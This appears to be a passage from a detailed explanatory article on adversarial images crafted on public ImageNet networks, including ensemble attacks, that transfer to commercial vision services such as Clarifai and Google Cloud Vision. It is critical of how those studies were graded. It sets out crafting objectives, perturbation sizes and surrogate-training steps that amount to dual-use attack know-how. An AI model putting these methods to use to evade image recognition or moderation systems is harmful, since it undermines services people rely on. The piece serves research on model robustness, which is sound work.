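# Transfer of adversarial images to commercial cloud vision services whose labels are unknown

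## Cloud vision services and what an attacker cannot see

An adversarial image is an image altered so that a computer vision model misreads it while a person still sees the original content. Attackers usually make one by computing how each pixel affects a model's answer, then shifting the pixels slightly in the directions that make the answer wrong. That calculation requires the model's internal parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of many image classifiers, but companies such as Clarifai, Google and Amazon, which sell image recognition over the internet, keep theirs on their own servers. A customer sends an image and gets labels back.

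An attacker without the service's parameters can craft an image on another model and send it to the service. The model that the attacker has full access to and uses to craft the image is the surrogate model, and the commercial system under attack is the target service. An image transfers if it was crafted on one model and also fools a different one. In 2016, researchers in Shanghai and Berkeley tried this on Clarifai, using surrogates trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and many of Clarifai's answers changed.

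### Why an image made for one model can fool another

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the Clarifai test, defines two kinds of attack on a classifier f that correctly labels a photograph x as y. An untargeted attack searches for an image x* that is close to x and for which f(x*) is anything other than y. A targeted attack must meet a stricter condition, f(x*) = y*, where y* is a label the attacker picked in advance. If the photograph shows a pug, the answer "poodle" is a success for an untargeted attack but a failure for a targeted attack aimed at "sea lion".

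It is not obvious that either kind of adversarial image should transfer. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of five public ImageNet models. A model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises its error fastest. The gradients of different models were almost at right angles, so the models did not share a single weak direction. Their decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where a model's answer changes, were much more alike. The researchers took a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted each model's answer across a plane of altered versions, with one axis along the gradient of a model called VGG-16 and the other in a random direction. The regions where the five models still answered correctly had closely matching outlines, and all were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random axis. A step that moves the image out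 of one model's correct region will therefore often move it out of the others' too.

That picture covers only one photograph and one plane, and Liu and colleagues offer it only as a partial explanation. It does suggest why targeted attacks transfer less readily than untargeted ones. Far from the original photograph, the five models disagreed about the label, and no model assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels anywhere in the plane. Models trained on similar photographs seem to agree fairly well about where the "anemone fish" region ends, but much less about which labels lie beyond it.

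### How large the change is

An attack is only interesting if the change to the image is small, and researchers measure the size of the change in two ways. A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. One measure, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any of these numbers, and the perturbation budget is the limit the attacker sets on it. Under a budget of 16, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136, and every other value in the image can also change by up to 16. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used this budget against Google's service in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* and considered the result hard for people to notice.

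The other measure is the root mean square deviation, or RMSD, which gives the typical size of the change. For an image with N values it is

RMSD = √( Σ (x*ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N ).

Suppose an image has 100 values and the attacker changes one of them by 100. The largest change is 100, but the RMSD is √(10,000 / 100) = 10. If the attacker instead changes all 100 values by 10, the RMSD and the largest change are both 10. The RMSD can never exceed the largest change, which helps in comparing tests that report different measures. For example, an image with an RMSD of 20 must exceed a limit of 16 on the largest change.

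### What a labelling service returns

A standard ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 categories. It assigns each category a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1, and returns the most probable category as its answer. The categories can be quite narrow, such as "viaduct", "dogsled" or "Old English sheepdog".

A commercial service returns a list of labels with scores. For a sample photograph in its documentation, Google Cloud returns Street (0.873), Snapshot (0.852), Town (0.848), Night (0.804) and Alley (0.713). The scores add up to about 4 because the service rates each label separately instead of dividing a fixed total among them. The labels describe the setting, the time of day and the type of picture, and the most specific description of the place, Alley, comes last. Google returns up to ten labels unless the customer requests a different number.

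Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar service called Rekognition, which arranges its labels in a hierarchy. In an example on AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, an image of a tulip returns "flower", "plant" and "tulip", all with a confidence of 99.0562. When Rekognition detects a car, it also returns the parent label "Vehicle" and the grandparent label "Transportation". Rekognition leaves out any label below 55 percent confidence unless the customer sets another limit, though AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* give the default as 50. An attack can therefore remove a label from the response just by lowering its confidence below the cut-off. It can also succeed only partly, for example by removing "tulip" but leaving "flower" and "plant".

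Even without an attack, such lists are hard to grade the way researchers grade ImageNet classifiers. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent Rekognition a picture of a baseball and got "Sports" at 91.7 percent, "Sphere" at 86.7 percent and "Baseball" at 78.9 percent. An image of the digit zero returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but not "Zero". All of these labels are accurate, but a grader who compares the top label with the right one would mark both results as errors. Clarifai's labels in 2016 were looser still. For an unaltered photograph of a pug, they included "pug", "friendship", "adorable", "purebred" and "sit". Anyone testing such a service has to decide which labels count as correct.

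### What the attacker does not know

The attacker chooses the image and reads the response but cannot see most of what happens in between, including the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and weights (the numbers it learned in training). Without the weights, the attacker cannot compute the model's gradient and so uses a surrogate. Jia and colleagues point out that commercial systems may combine several models.

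The training data are also secret. Mao and colleagues note that commercial providers train on far more complicated and noisier datasets than the public ones, so a surrogate trained on ImageNet may have learned from quite different images. If transfer depends on models having similar decision boundaries, this difference is a reason to expect less transfer.

An attacker may also not know the label space, the set of labels that a model can return. Liu and colleagues did not have Clarifai's. This matters most for a targeted attack, because someone who aims for "stupa", an ImageNet category, cannot tell beforehand whether the service has that label or only a related one, like "temple".

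An attacker can easily overlook preprocessing, which is whatever the service does to an image before the model receives it. Rekognition accepts images with sides as short as 80 pixels and files as large as 15 MB. Image classifiers commonly work at a fixed size, so the service presumably rescales most uploads. Rescaling blends neighbouring pixels and may blur a pattern that the attacker computed pixel by pixel. AWS does disclose that Rekognition corrects the rotation of a JPEG image if the file records the camera's orientation.

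### Earlier attacks on models the researchers had trained

Attacks on commercial machine learning before the Clarifai test had higher success rates, but under much easier conditions. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, began with MetaMind, a company that automatically trained models on labelled datasets uploaded by its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale. After 36 hours, MetaMind gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy but told them nothing about its architecture or weights.

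They then acted as an attacker who had never seen those 50,000 images and could only submit an image and receive a digit as its label. The attacker starts with either 150 digits from MNIST's separate test set or 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. MetaMind's model labels them, and the attacker trains a surrogate on the result. For each image, the attacker then works out which pixel changes most affect the surrogate's score for MetaMind's label, takes a small step along those changes, and sends the new image to MetaMind for a label. This step is meant to place new examples near the boundaries between labels. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 trackpad digits into 6,400 images.

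The surrogates were mediocre at reading digits, and the one that started from the trackpad drawings got only 67% of the MNIST test digits right. MetaMind's model still misread most of the 10,000 adversarial images crafted on each surrogate, including 84.24% of those from the MNIST-based surrogate and 78.72% of those from the trackpad version. The attacks were untargeted, but as the changes to the images grew larger, the model increasingly answered 4 or 8, whatever the digit.

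Papernot and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that they trained through Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API. This time their surrogates used logistic regression, a simple method that weighs each pixel and adds up the results, and each needed only 800 queries. Amazon's model misread 96.19% of the adversarial images, and Google's misread 88.94%. Amazon's model was an easy target because it also used logistic regression, according to its documentation. A neural-network surrogate with the same number of queries fooled it less often, 87.44% of the time. The researchers could not find out what method Google used, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, stresses that neither platform claimed to rely on deep learning alone.

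The three hosted models misread only about 5 to 8 percent of unaltered digits, so ordinary mistakes explain little of these rates. The size of the change explains more. The researchers allowed every pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 76 on the scale from 0 to 255, nearly five times the limit that Jia and colleagues later used on photographs. A bold pen stroke on a plain background stays legible after a change that large, but a photograph would look badly damaged.

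These experiments are a poor guide to a service like Clarifai, though, because the researchers knew so much. They had supplied the training data, and with it the ten classes. Even the imagined attacker, who had no access to the training set, knew that every answer would be a digit from 0 to 9 and could collect typical examples, so telling a right answer from a wrong one took no judgement. Liu and colleagues point out that only the model and its training process were unknown in the earlier work, whereas at Clarifai the training data and the labels were unknown too. They also used existing public models as surrogates, rather than querying Clarifai to build their own.

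Google's Prediction API and Cloud Vision API have sometimes been confused. Customers used the Prediction API to train models on their own data, while the Cloud Vision API provides a model that Google has already trained on Google's data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) and Jia and colleagues both make this distinction explicitly. The 88.94% figure is for the Prediction API and is not evidence about Cloud Vision.

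### The services on sale in 2026

Amazon and Google both still sell general image labelling. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, Amazon closed Rekognition's streaming-video and bulk-image features to new customers on April 30, 2026, but left the rest of the service, including label detection, unchanged. Google Cloud lists label detection as a function of its Vision API.

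Amazon discloses more about its labels than Google does. Since July 2021, customers have been able to download the complete list of labels that Rekognition supports (AWS, 2021). The list has thousands of entries, and AWS also documents their hierarchy. An attacker can therefore check in advance whether a target such as "stupa" exists, though the model's architecture, weights and training data remain closed. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* put the number of entities at more than 10,000 in June 2017. In *Model changes*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer asked how the company communicates which entities the model supports. The reply linked to the release notes and two reference pages but contained no list.

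Neither company lets customers stay on one model version permanently. Rekognition's response includes the label model's version number, but the request has no field for choosing a version, and AWS says it updates these models frequently. Google lets customers request "builtin/stable" or "builtin/latest", but each name refers to whichever model currently has that status. When Google released a new label model in August 2024, it gave customers 90 days to try it before it became the default, and another 90 days to keep using the old one as "builtin/legacy". Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues complain in *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) that providers do not adequately tell developers how such services evolve. Attack researchers outside these companies therefore cannot rerun an old test on the model that produced the original answers.

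## How an image is crafted against several ImageNet models at once

Liu and colleagues crafted their images on the same five ImageNet networks whose gradients they compared: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They randomly chose 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, and for each one they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. For a photograph of a viaduct, for example, the target was "window screen".

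### Crafting against one model

Write p(y) for the probability that a network gives the true label y when it receives the altered image x*. For an untargeted attack, the researchers searched for the x* that minimises

λ · d(x, x*) − log(1 − p(y)).

Here d is the RMSD between the photograph and the altered image, and λ is a constant that sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The second term is close to 0 when the network has all but ruled out the true label, and it grows without limit as the network becomes certain of it. For a targeted attack with target label y*, they minimised

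λ · d(x, x*) − log p(y*),

which falls as the network's probability for the target rises.

The search starts from the original photograph. In each round, a standard optimisation method called Adam computes the gradient and shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. After 100 rounds, the objective had stopped falling. Adam also rescales its steps, so how far a pixel value moves in one round depends largely on a setting called the learning rate rather than on the steepness of the gradient.

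The researchers set λ, the weight on the distance penalty, to zero throughout and found that Adam, starting from the photograph, still reached an adversarial image nearby. The learning rate controlled the size of the change. At a rate of 0.125, the untargeted images had an RMSD of about 1.2 to 1.6. They always fooled the network they were made from, but the other networks still labelled 84 to 100 percent of them correctly. At a rate of 4, the RMSD rose to about 23, and the other networks labelled 5 to 39 percent correctly.

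So the images that transferred were altered more than the ones people often associate with adversarial attacks, which are barely changed. The method doesn't limit the change to any single pixel value, and an image with an RMSD of 23 must exceed the per-pixel limit of 16 that later researchers used against Google.

Liu and colleagues also tried a faster method that computes the gradient once and takes a single large step along it. Its untargeted images transferred about as well, with the other networks classifying 7 to 25 percent of them correctly. Its targeted images almost always failed, even on the network used to compute the gradient, which gave the target label to at most 1 percent of them. A single step can only reach images on one straight line from the photograph, and few of the 1,000 labels occur along that line, so the target is usually missing.

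### Crafting against an ensemble

An ensemble attack crafts one image against several surrogate models, on the guess that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. This matters most to an attacker who cannot send trial images to the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that such an attacker has to build images that fool most models.

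With k surrogates, the targeted objective becomes

−log( α₁p₁(y*) + α₂p₂(y*) + … + αₖpₖ(y*) ) + λ · d(x, x*),

where p₁(y*) is the first surrogate's probability for the target label, and so on. The weights α add up to 1. The sum inside the logarithm is therefore a weighted average of the surrogates' probabilities. The untargeted version works the same way with the true label, and drives its average probability down.

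In each experiment, Liu and colleagues used four of the five networks as surrogates and held out the fifth as the unknown target. Each surrogate had a weight of 1/4, and λ was again zero. In each of 100 rounds, they computed a separate Adam update for each surrogate, at a learning rate of 8, and applied the sum of the four updates to the image. Because Adam rescales each update, a surrogate with a steep gradient does not dominate the sum.

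### A worked example

Suppose the attacker wants three surrogates, A, B and C, to label a photograph of a pug "sea lion", and weights them equally. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Image | A | B | C | Average | −log(average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Crafted on A alone | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
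| Moderate success on all three | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Strong success on A and B only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Even if A gave "sea lion" a probability of 1 for the image crafted on A alone, the average would only rise from 0.33 to 0.34. Any larger increase has to come from B and C, so the search moves towards changes that work on more than one model.

This objective's weakness, shown in the last two rows, is that an image can have a high average when the models disagree. The third image makes "sea lion" the top label on all three surrogates, but the fourth scores better even though it barely changes C's output. If the target service resembles C, the attacker would be better off with the third image.

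An attacker could instead take the negative logarithm for each surrogate separately and average the three results. This would give 0.58 for the third image and 1.34 for the fourth, reversing their order. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared these two approaches and a third, which averages the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They crafted untargeted images on three surrogates, with a limit of 16 on the largest change, and tested them on a fourth network. With their strongest crafting method, averaging the logits fooled the fourth network 70 to 88 percent of the time, depending on which network was held out. Averaging the probabilities fooled it 67 to 83 percent of the time, and averaging the negative logarithms 65 to 82 percent.

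Averaging the losses was thus the worst choice by a small margin, despite its advantage in the example. But the comparison used an untargeted attack that raises the loss, which has no upper limit, so one badly fooled surrogate can dominate the average. The comparison does not show which choice is best for targeted attacks.

### What happened on the held-out networks

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results with each network in turn as the unknown target. The matching rate is the share of targeted images to which the network assigns the target label, and accuracy is the share of untargeted images that it still labels correctly. An attacker wants a high matching rate and a low accuracy. The single-surrogate columns show results for the most successful of the four possible surrogates.

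| Held-out network | Matching rate, best single surrogate | Matching rate, four surrogates | Accuracy, best single surrogate | Accuracy, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5% | 5% |

Crafting images on four surrogate networks at once helped targeted attacks most. An image crafted on one network always produced the target label on that network, but almost never on another. With four surrogates, a network not used in the crafting returned the target label for 11 to 46 percent of the images.

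The ensemble images had larger changes than the single-surrogate images, with an RMSD of about 30 instead of 23. This does not explain the improvement, because the matching rate on other networks never exceeded 5 percent even when the researchers raised the single-surrogate images to an RMSD of about 31.

For untargeted attacks, images crafted on the ensemble transferred better than those crafted on a single surrogate, and with a smaller change. Their RMSD was about 17, against about 23 for a single surrogate, and the held-out network classified at most 6 percent of them correctly. GoogLeNet was the exception. Images crafted on VGG-16 alone already reduced its accuracy to 5 percent, so the ensemble only made the change smaller.

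Targeted attacks worked much better on the three ResNets than on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. When one ResNet was held out, the other two were still among the surrogates, whereas the ensemble contained no network as similar to VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. The 11 and 24 percent figures are therefore probably a better guide to an unfamiliar commercial model than the 46 percent, unless the company uses something like a ResNet. The test used 100 photographs, so each percentage point is a single image and the small differences among the ResNets mean little.

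The surrogates did not always return the target label either. Their matching rates, meaning the share of images given the target label, ranged from 63 to 99 percent. VGG-16's rate was at least 97 percent whenever it was in the ensemble, while GoogLeNet's fell as low as 63 percent. This unevenness is expected from the worked example, and Liu and colleagues give the same reason for it, which is that nothing in the objective directly forces any one surrogate to choose the target.

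All these figures count only a network's top label. If a match anywhere in the top five is enough, the held-out matching rates rise to between 32 and 88 percent. The untargeted attack does worse under top-five counting, because the true label was still in the held-out network's top five for 11 to 20 percent of the images. Commercial services return a list of labels, so the choice of counting method matters there too.

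### What the geometry explains

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over the 100 photographs, the cosines between the gradients of different networks were only 0.01 to 0.04.

These nearly perpendicular gradients help explain why a targeted image made from a single network fails on others, and why a single large step works poorly for an ensemble. A small step that raises VGG-16's probability for "sea lion" has almost no effect on ResNet-152's. If four gradients are equally long and at right angles, their average lies at 60 degrees to each, so a step along it initially makes half as much progress against each network as an equally long step along that network's own gradient. The held-out network still classified 19 to 23 percent of the one-step ensemble images correctly, a far higher share than for the images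 made in 100 rounds.

The gradients don't explain why the fifth network is fooled. If its gradient is at right angles to the other four, adding up their steps should leave its output roughly unchanged, but this holds only for very small changes to the image, and these changes are large.

Over longer distances, the close match between the networks' boundaries matters more. Liu and colleagues returned to their photograph of an anemone fish and crafted a targeted image on every network except ResNet-101. They then plotted the region where each network returned the target label, on a plane through the photograph and the targeted image. The regions of the four surrogates largely coincided. ResNet-101's region had almost the same centre but was much smaller. Crafting on several models seems to bring the image near the middle of a region that the models share, and a smaller region in the held-out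 model would explain why the attack often fails there. But this plot also covers only one photograph, and the attack determined one of the axes, so it cannot show how common such shared regions are.

The plots also suggest why very small changes do not transfer. The region where VGG-16 recognised the anemone fish contained a small hole where it misclassified the image, and none of the other networks had that hole. A search that takes tiny steps can end up in such a hole and fool only one model. Dong and colleagues think this is one reason images made by repeated small steps often transfer badly. They added momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next and may help the search escape such holes.

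A larger change to an image does not always make the attack more likely to succeed. When Liu and colleagues moved another photograph steadily along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction switched between right and wrong several times before it stayed wrong.

The networks also agreed on wrong labels more often than chance would predict. When two networks both misclassified an image crafted on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13 to 40 percent of cases, even though 999 wrong labels were possible. "Jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label for four of the five networks. One possible explanation is that the altered images contain a jigsaw-like texture that several networks detect. If so, some of the transfer comes from a visible pattern rather than a hidden quirk of the models.

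*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) concludes that it is difficult to predict whether an individual adversarial image will transfer. The study estimated how readily adversarial images made from different starting points transfer. For targeted attacks, the average was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no starting point scored above 0.6.

All five networks also learned the same labels from the same collection of photographs, which may be one reason their boundaries are similar. The laboratory results therefore don't show whether a commercial model's boundaries would be similar too.

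### Ensemble attacks since 2016

Later researchers have mostly changed which surrogates they use and how they combine them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) mixes convolutional networks, which include all five of the 2016 models, with vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) selects surrogates whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) adjusts each surrogate's weight during crafting instead of weighting them all equally. Choosing varied surrogates has some theoretical support. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*,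 show that an image transfers better when it strongly fools the models on average and when their predictions vary more, though an attacker cannot maximise both at once.

Adding more surrogates also helps. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that tested Clarifai, used between 1 and 64 surrogates. Targeted success on held-out classifiers rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same amount. With many surrogates, averaging the gradients worked less well because they largely cancelled out. This fits the 2016 measurements, since the average of 64 equally long gradients at right angles to each other is an eighth as long as each one. The team instead used a method that favours directions the gradients share.

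More elaborate ways of combining surrogates have a weaker record. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested eight ensemble attacks under the same conditions, with four convolutional surrogates and a perturbation limit of 16. Plain averaging achieved an untargeted success rate of 66.8 percent across 13 models and defences, including the surrogates, while the best newer method reached 74.1 percent. The researchers conclude that adaptive methods beat plain averaging, but the four they cite scored between 59.7 and 67.1 percent, which hardly supports this.

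In a targeted test, plain averaging produced the target label about 99 percent of the time or more on three of the four surrogates, but only 40.4 percent of the time on the fourth, VGG-16. The rate was below 1 percent on each of the four transformers.

An attacker may no longer need an ensemble for a targeted attack, at least between ImageNet models. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that targeted transfer had looked harder than it was, mainly because researchers usually stopped their attacks after a few rounds. Wang and colleagues tested L2T, which transforms the image before computing each gradient, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. It produced the target label 79 to 89 percent of the time on three other convolutional networks and 42 to 94 percent on the four transformers. The 4 percent ceiling from 2016 therefore came largely from the crafting methods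 of the time.

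## The 2016 test on Clarifai

Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai the 100 original photographs and 400 adversarial versions they had already tested in the laboratory, to see whether the images that fooled public networks would also fool a company's model.

### The service in 2016

Clarifai had become known through the 2013 ImageNet contest, where its entries took the first five places for classification. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, all five used models trained on the contest's photographs, and the top two each added a model trained on other categories.

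Clarifai's training data were secret in 2016, but they may have been related to the surrogates' data. If Clarifai was still training partly on ImageNet, its decision boundaries may have been closer to the surrogates' than those of a company that had never used ImageNet.

Clarifai's labels, at least, went well beyond ImageNet's. The *Images* page of Clarifai's documentation includes a sample response from November 2016, the month the paper appeared. For a picture of a train, the service returned 20 labels, starting with "train" (0.999) and "railway" (0.998). Lower-ranked labels included "no person", "business" and "fast", and the last, "terminal", scored 0.923. The labels for another image in the same documentation included "blur", "art", "abstract", "Christmas" and "love".

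### What the researchers sent and what came back

Half of the 400 adversarial images were untargeted and half targeted. In each half, 100 images were crafted on VGG-16 alone and 100 on an ensemble of ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. ResNet-152 was the network held out of this ensemble, so its laboratory results on the same images can be compared with Clarifai's.

| Set of 100 images | Average RMSD | Labels irrelevant to the true content | Labels close to the target |
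|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 22.5 | no figure | not applicable |
| Untargeted, four surrogates | 17.2 | no figure | not applicable |
| Targeted, VGG-16 | 23.6 | 57% | 2% |
| Targeted, four surrogates | 30.7 | 76% | 18% |

Liu and colleagues report only that most of the untargeted images transferred, whichever surrogates were used to make them. The 57 and 76 percent figures therefore have to substitute for an untargeted result. They are misclassification rates, the share of images for which the service returned no acceptable label for the true content, but the images were built to reach a particular target.

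The paper prints 18 examples, and these four give an idea of the range.

| Photograph | Labels for the original | Target | Labels for the adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | pug, friendship, adorable, purebred, sit | sea lion | sea seal, ocean, head, sea, cute |
| Rose hip | fruit, fall, food, little, wildlife | stupa | Buddha, gold, temple, celebration, artistic |
| Zebra | equid, stripe, savanna, zebra, safari | apiary | wood, people, outdoors, nature |
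| Mongoose | fox, rodent, predator, fur, park | maillot (a swimsuit) | motley, shape, horizontal, abstract, bright |

The first two results are striking because a pug has nothing to do with the ocean, or a rose hip with Buddha. The zebra's new labels would suit an apiary, but also many other outdoor scenes. The mongoose's new labels have no evident connection with a swimsuit.

The target's own name does not appear among the printed labels in any of the 18 examples, so "close to the target" has to mean something looser than an exact match. The closest labels are near-synonyms, such as "sea seal" for "sea lion". Several responses contain only a broader category, such as "insect" for "fly" or "vehicle" for "amphibious vehicle".

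### How the researchers judged the answers

Liu and colleagues say all these figures are based on "a subjective measure". They mention no written rule for deciding when a label is irrelevant or close, no second, independent grader, and no attempt to hide from the grader which surrogates an image came from. A grader who knows the target is "apiary" and hopes to find it may see a connection in "wood" and "outdoors" that someone else would miss. Later studies replaced this kind of judgement with lists and other explicit rules.

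The researchers judged Clarifai's labels correct for all 100 original photographs, but their standard was loose. The five labels printed for a photograph of a broom are "dust", "brick", "rustic", "stone" and "dirty", and those for an Old English sheepdog include the wrong breeds "poodle" and "retriever". This leniency made success harder for the attack in one way, because changing the breed was not enough, whereas in the laboratory any wrong top label counted as a success.

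Leniency has the opposite effect on a targeted attack, and a long list of labels strengthens that effect. Clarifai's *Prediction Parameters*, from a later version of the documentation, gives 20 labels as the default. If the researchers also received about 20 per image, each adversarial image had about 20 chances to produce a label that resembled the target.

The printed labels are also a selection. For the main set of examples, Liu and colleagues counted how often each label appeared across all of Clarifai's responses, sorted each image's labels from rarest to most common, with confidence used only to break ties, and printed the first five. A specific label like "sea seal" therefore goes to the front even if Clarifai ranked it near the bottom, while a common one like "dog" may be missing from the printed list even though Clarifai returned it. One adversarial photograph of a French bulldog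 still has "pet" among its five labels.

The paper prints 18 examples, and 18 ensemble images were judged close to their targets, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether these are the same images or which surrogates produced the examples. If they are the same, about a third of the successes are doubtful, and a stricter grader might have counted about 12. Besides the mongoose and the zebra, the doubtful cases are a harvester aimed at "prairie chicken" (labeled "wildlife" and "animal"), a yurt aimed at "comic book" ("graffiti" and "painting"), broccoli aimed at "hamster" ("bird" and "animal"), and a water buffalo aimed at "rugby ball" ("pastime").

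Even so, lenient grading alone is a poor explanation for the 18 percent. The VGG-16 images had the same targets and presumably the same grader, but only two of them counted as matches. If the grader had accepted almost any response, that set should have scored much higher. The comparison would be stronger if the grader had not known which set each image came from.

The grading is hard for outsiders to check because they can regrade little beyond the printed examples. Liu and colleagues released their code with the list of photographs and targets, but the code supports only GoogLeNet, and they promised to add the ensemble later. The accompanying description has no mention of a file of Clarifai's responses.

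### How much 100 photographs can show

With only 100 images in each set, the percentages are uncertain even if every grade is right, because a different draw of photographs could have given different rates. The 95 percent interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 1 to 7 percent for the VGG-16 images and from about 12 to 27 percent for the ensemble images.

The difference between the two rates is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both sets used the same photographs and targets. Even if the two VGG-16 successes and the 18 ensemble successes all involved different photographs, which is the least favourable case for the ensemble, two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 less than once in 2,000 times.

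Mao and colleagues later criticised earlier work on cloud services for having too few observations for statistical tests and no suitable metrics. The second complaint fits the Clarifai test better than the first, because the test defined success vaguely and more photographs would not have fixed that. Its hundred photographs are enough to distinguish a 2 percent rate from an 18 percent rate, but too few to show which kinds of photographs or targets work best. All of them came from ImageNet, so the rates may not hold for the pictures that Clarifai's customers send.

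### How much of the effect comes from the size of the change

The two targeted sets were made with different surrogates, but the ensemble images were also about 30 percent more distorted, and either difference could have raised the success rate. The researchers did not send Clarifai any control images, such as photographs with random noise of the same size, so the test cannot separate errors caused by the adversarial pattern from errors that any equally large disturbance would cause.

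As a control in the laboratory, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount, to the 100 photographs. When the noise had the same RMSD as the targeted VGG-16 images, 23.6, the five networks misclassified 14 to 33 percent of the photographs. At an RMSD of 32.3, slightly above that of the ensemble images, they misclassified 26 to 55 percent.

These figures don't measure Clarifai, which may have been more or less robust to noise than the laboratory networks. They also count any wrong top label as an error, whereas Clarifai's labels had to be irrelevant to the image. But they make it plausible that plain distortion caused a fair share of the 57 and 76 percent. Distortion may also explain some or all of the 19-point gap between the two sets, since going from the smaller amount of noise to the larger one raised the laboratory networks' error rates by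 10 to 22 points without any adversarial computation.

Eleven of Clarifai's 18 printed responses to adversarial images include a word for art or decoration, such as "illustration", "print" or "artistic". Such words almost never appear in its responses to the originals. Clarifai's model may have been reacting to a visible texture that made the photographs look like artwork. If so, part of the misclassification rate is due to the images looking processed.

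Distortion is a much weaker explanation for the targeted result. Noise did not produce the target label on any of the five networks at any size tested. In the laboratory, enlarging the changes in the targeted VGG-16 images to about the ensemble's level did not help either. The rise from 2 to 18 percent on Clarifai is therefore probably due more to the ensemble than to the extra distortion. The Clarifai test alone cannot establish this, because the researchers did not send the more heavily altered VGG-16 images to the service.

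The paper gives no figures comparing how often the two untargeted sets fooled Clarifai. The ensemble images in that pair were less distorted, with an RMSD of 17.2 against 22.5, so if they had fooled Clarifai more often, distortion could not have been the reason.

### Clarifai compared with the held-out network

The same 100 ensemble images produced the target label 38 percent of the time on ResNet-152, about twice Clarifai's 18 percent. The real gap is probably wider, because success on ResNet-152 required the exact target to rank first among 1,000 labels, while success on Clarifai required only a label close in meaning. Clarifai also returned a list of labels, so a fairer comparison counts ResNet-152's top five, which included the target for 87 percent of the images.

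A large drop is unsurprising, since two of the surrogates were closely related to ResNet-152 and there may have been none closely related to Clarifai's model. Clarifai may also have had no label close to some of the targets, in which case those attacks could not succeed however well the images transferred. Liu and colleagues call it "fairly surprising" that a considerable share of the images still received labels similar to the target.

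The VGG-16 images matched their targets 2 percent of the time on both ResNet-152 and Clarifai, so their failure on Clarifai needs no explanation specific to the service.

### What was new

Liu and colleagues describe their paper as the first to document both untargeted and targeted attacks on a state-of-the-art online image classifier whose model and training data the attacker did not know. They did not know Clarifai's list of labels either. The earlier attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google used the services' answers to build surrogates, but Liu and colleagues finished their images before sending them to Clarifai and used its answers only to measure the result.

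The result is in a sense conservative, because the researchers picked each target from ImageNet's labels without checking which labels Clarifai used, and they counted every image rather than the best of several attempts. An attacker who can see the answers and try again has an easier task.

A year later, in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues at MIT (2017) also claimed the "first targeted adversarial attack" on a commercially deployed machine learning system, in their case Google Cloud Vision. They used a different method, a query attack, which sends many trial images to the service and adjusts the image according to the responses. To make Google label a photograph of skiers "dog", they started from a photograph of a dog, which the service already labelled "dog", and changed it step by step to look like the skiers while keeping "dog" among the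 returned labels.

The claim is too broad if the 18 percent result on Clarifai counts as targeted success, and the Clarifai paper had already appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. The claim is easier to defend if a targeted attack must produce the exact label the attacker chose. Ilyas and colleagues got the label "dog" itself, while the printed Clarifai examples show only labels related to the target. However, they demonstrated their attack on a single photograph of skiers, so there is no success rate to compare with the 18 percent.

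## Later tests on labelling, object detection, explicit-content and text-reading services

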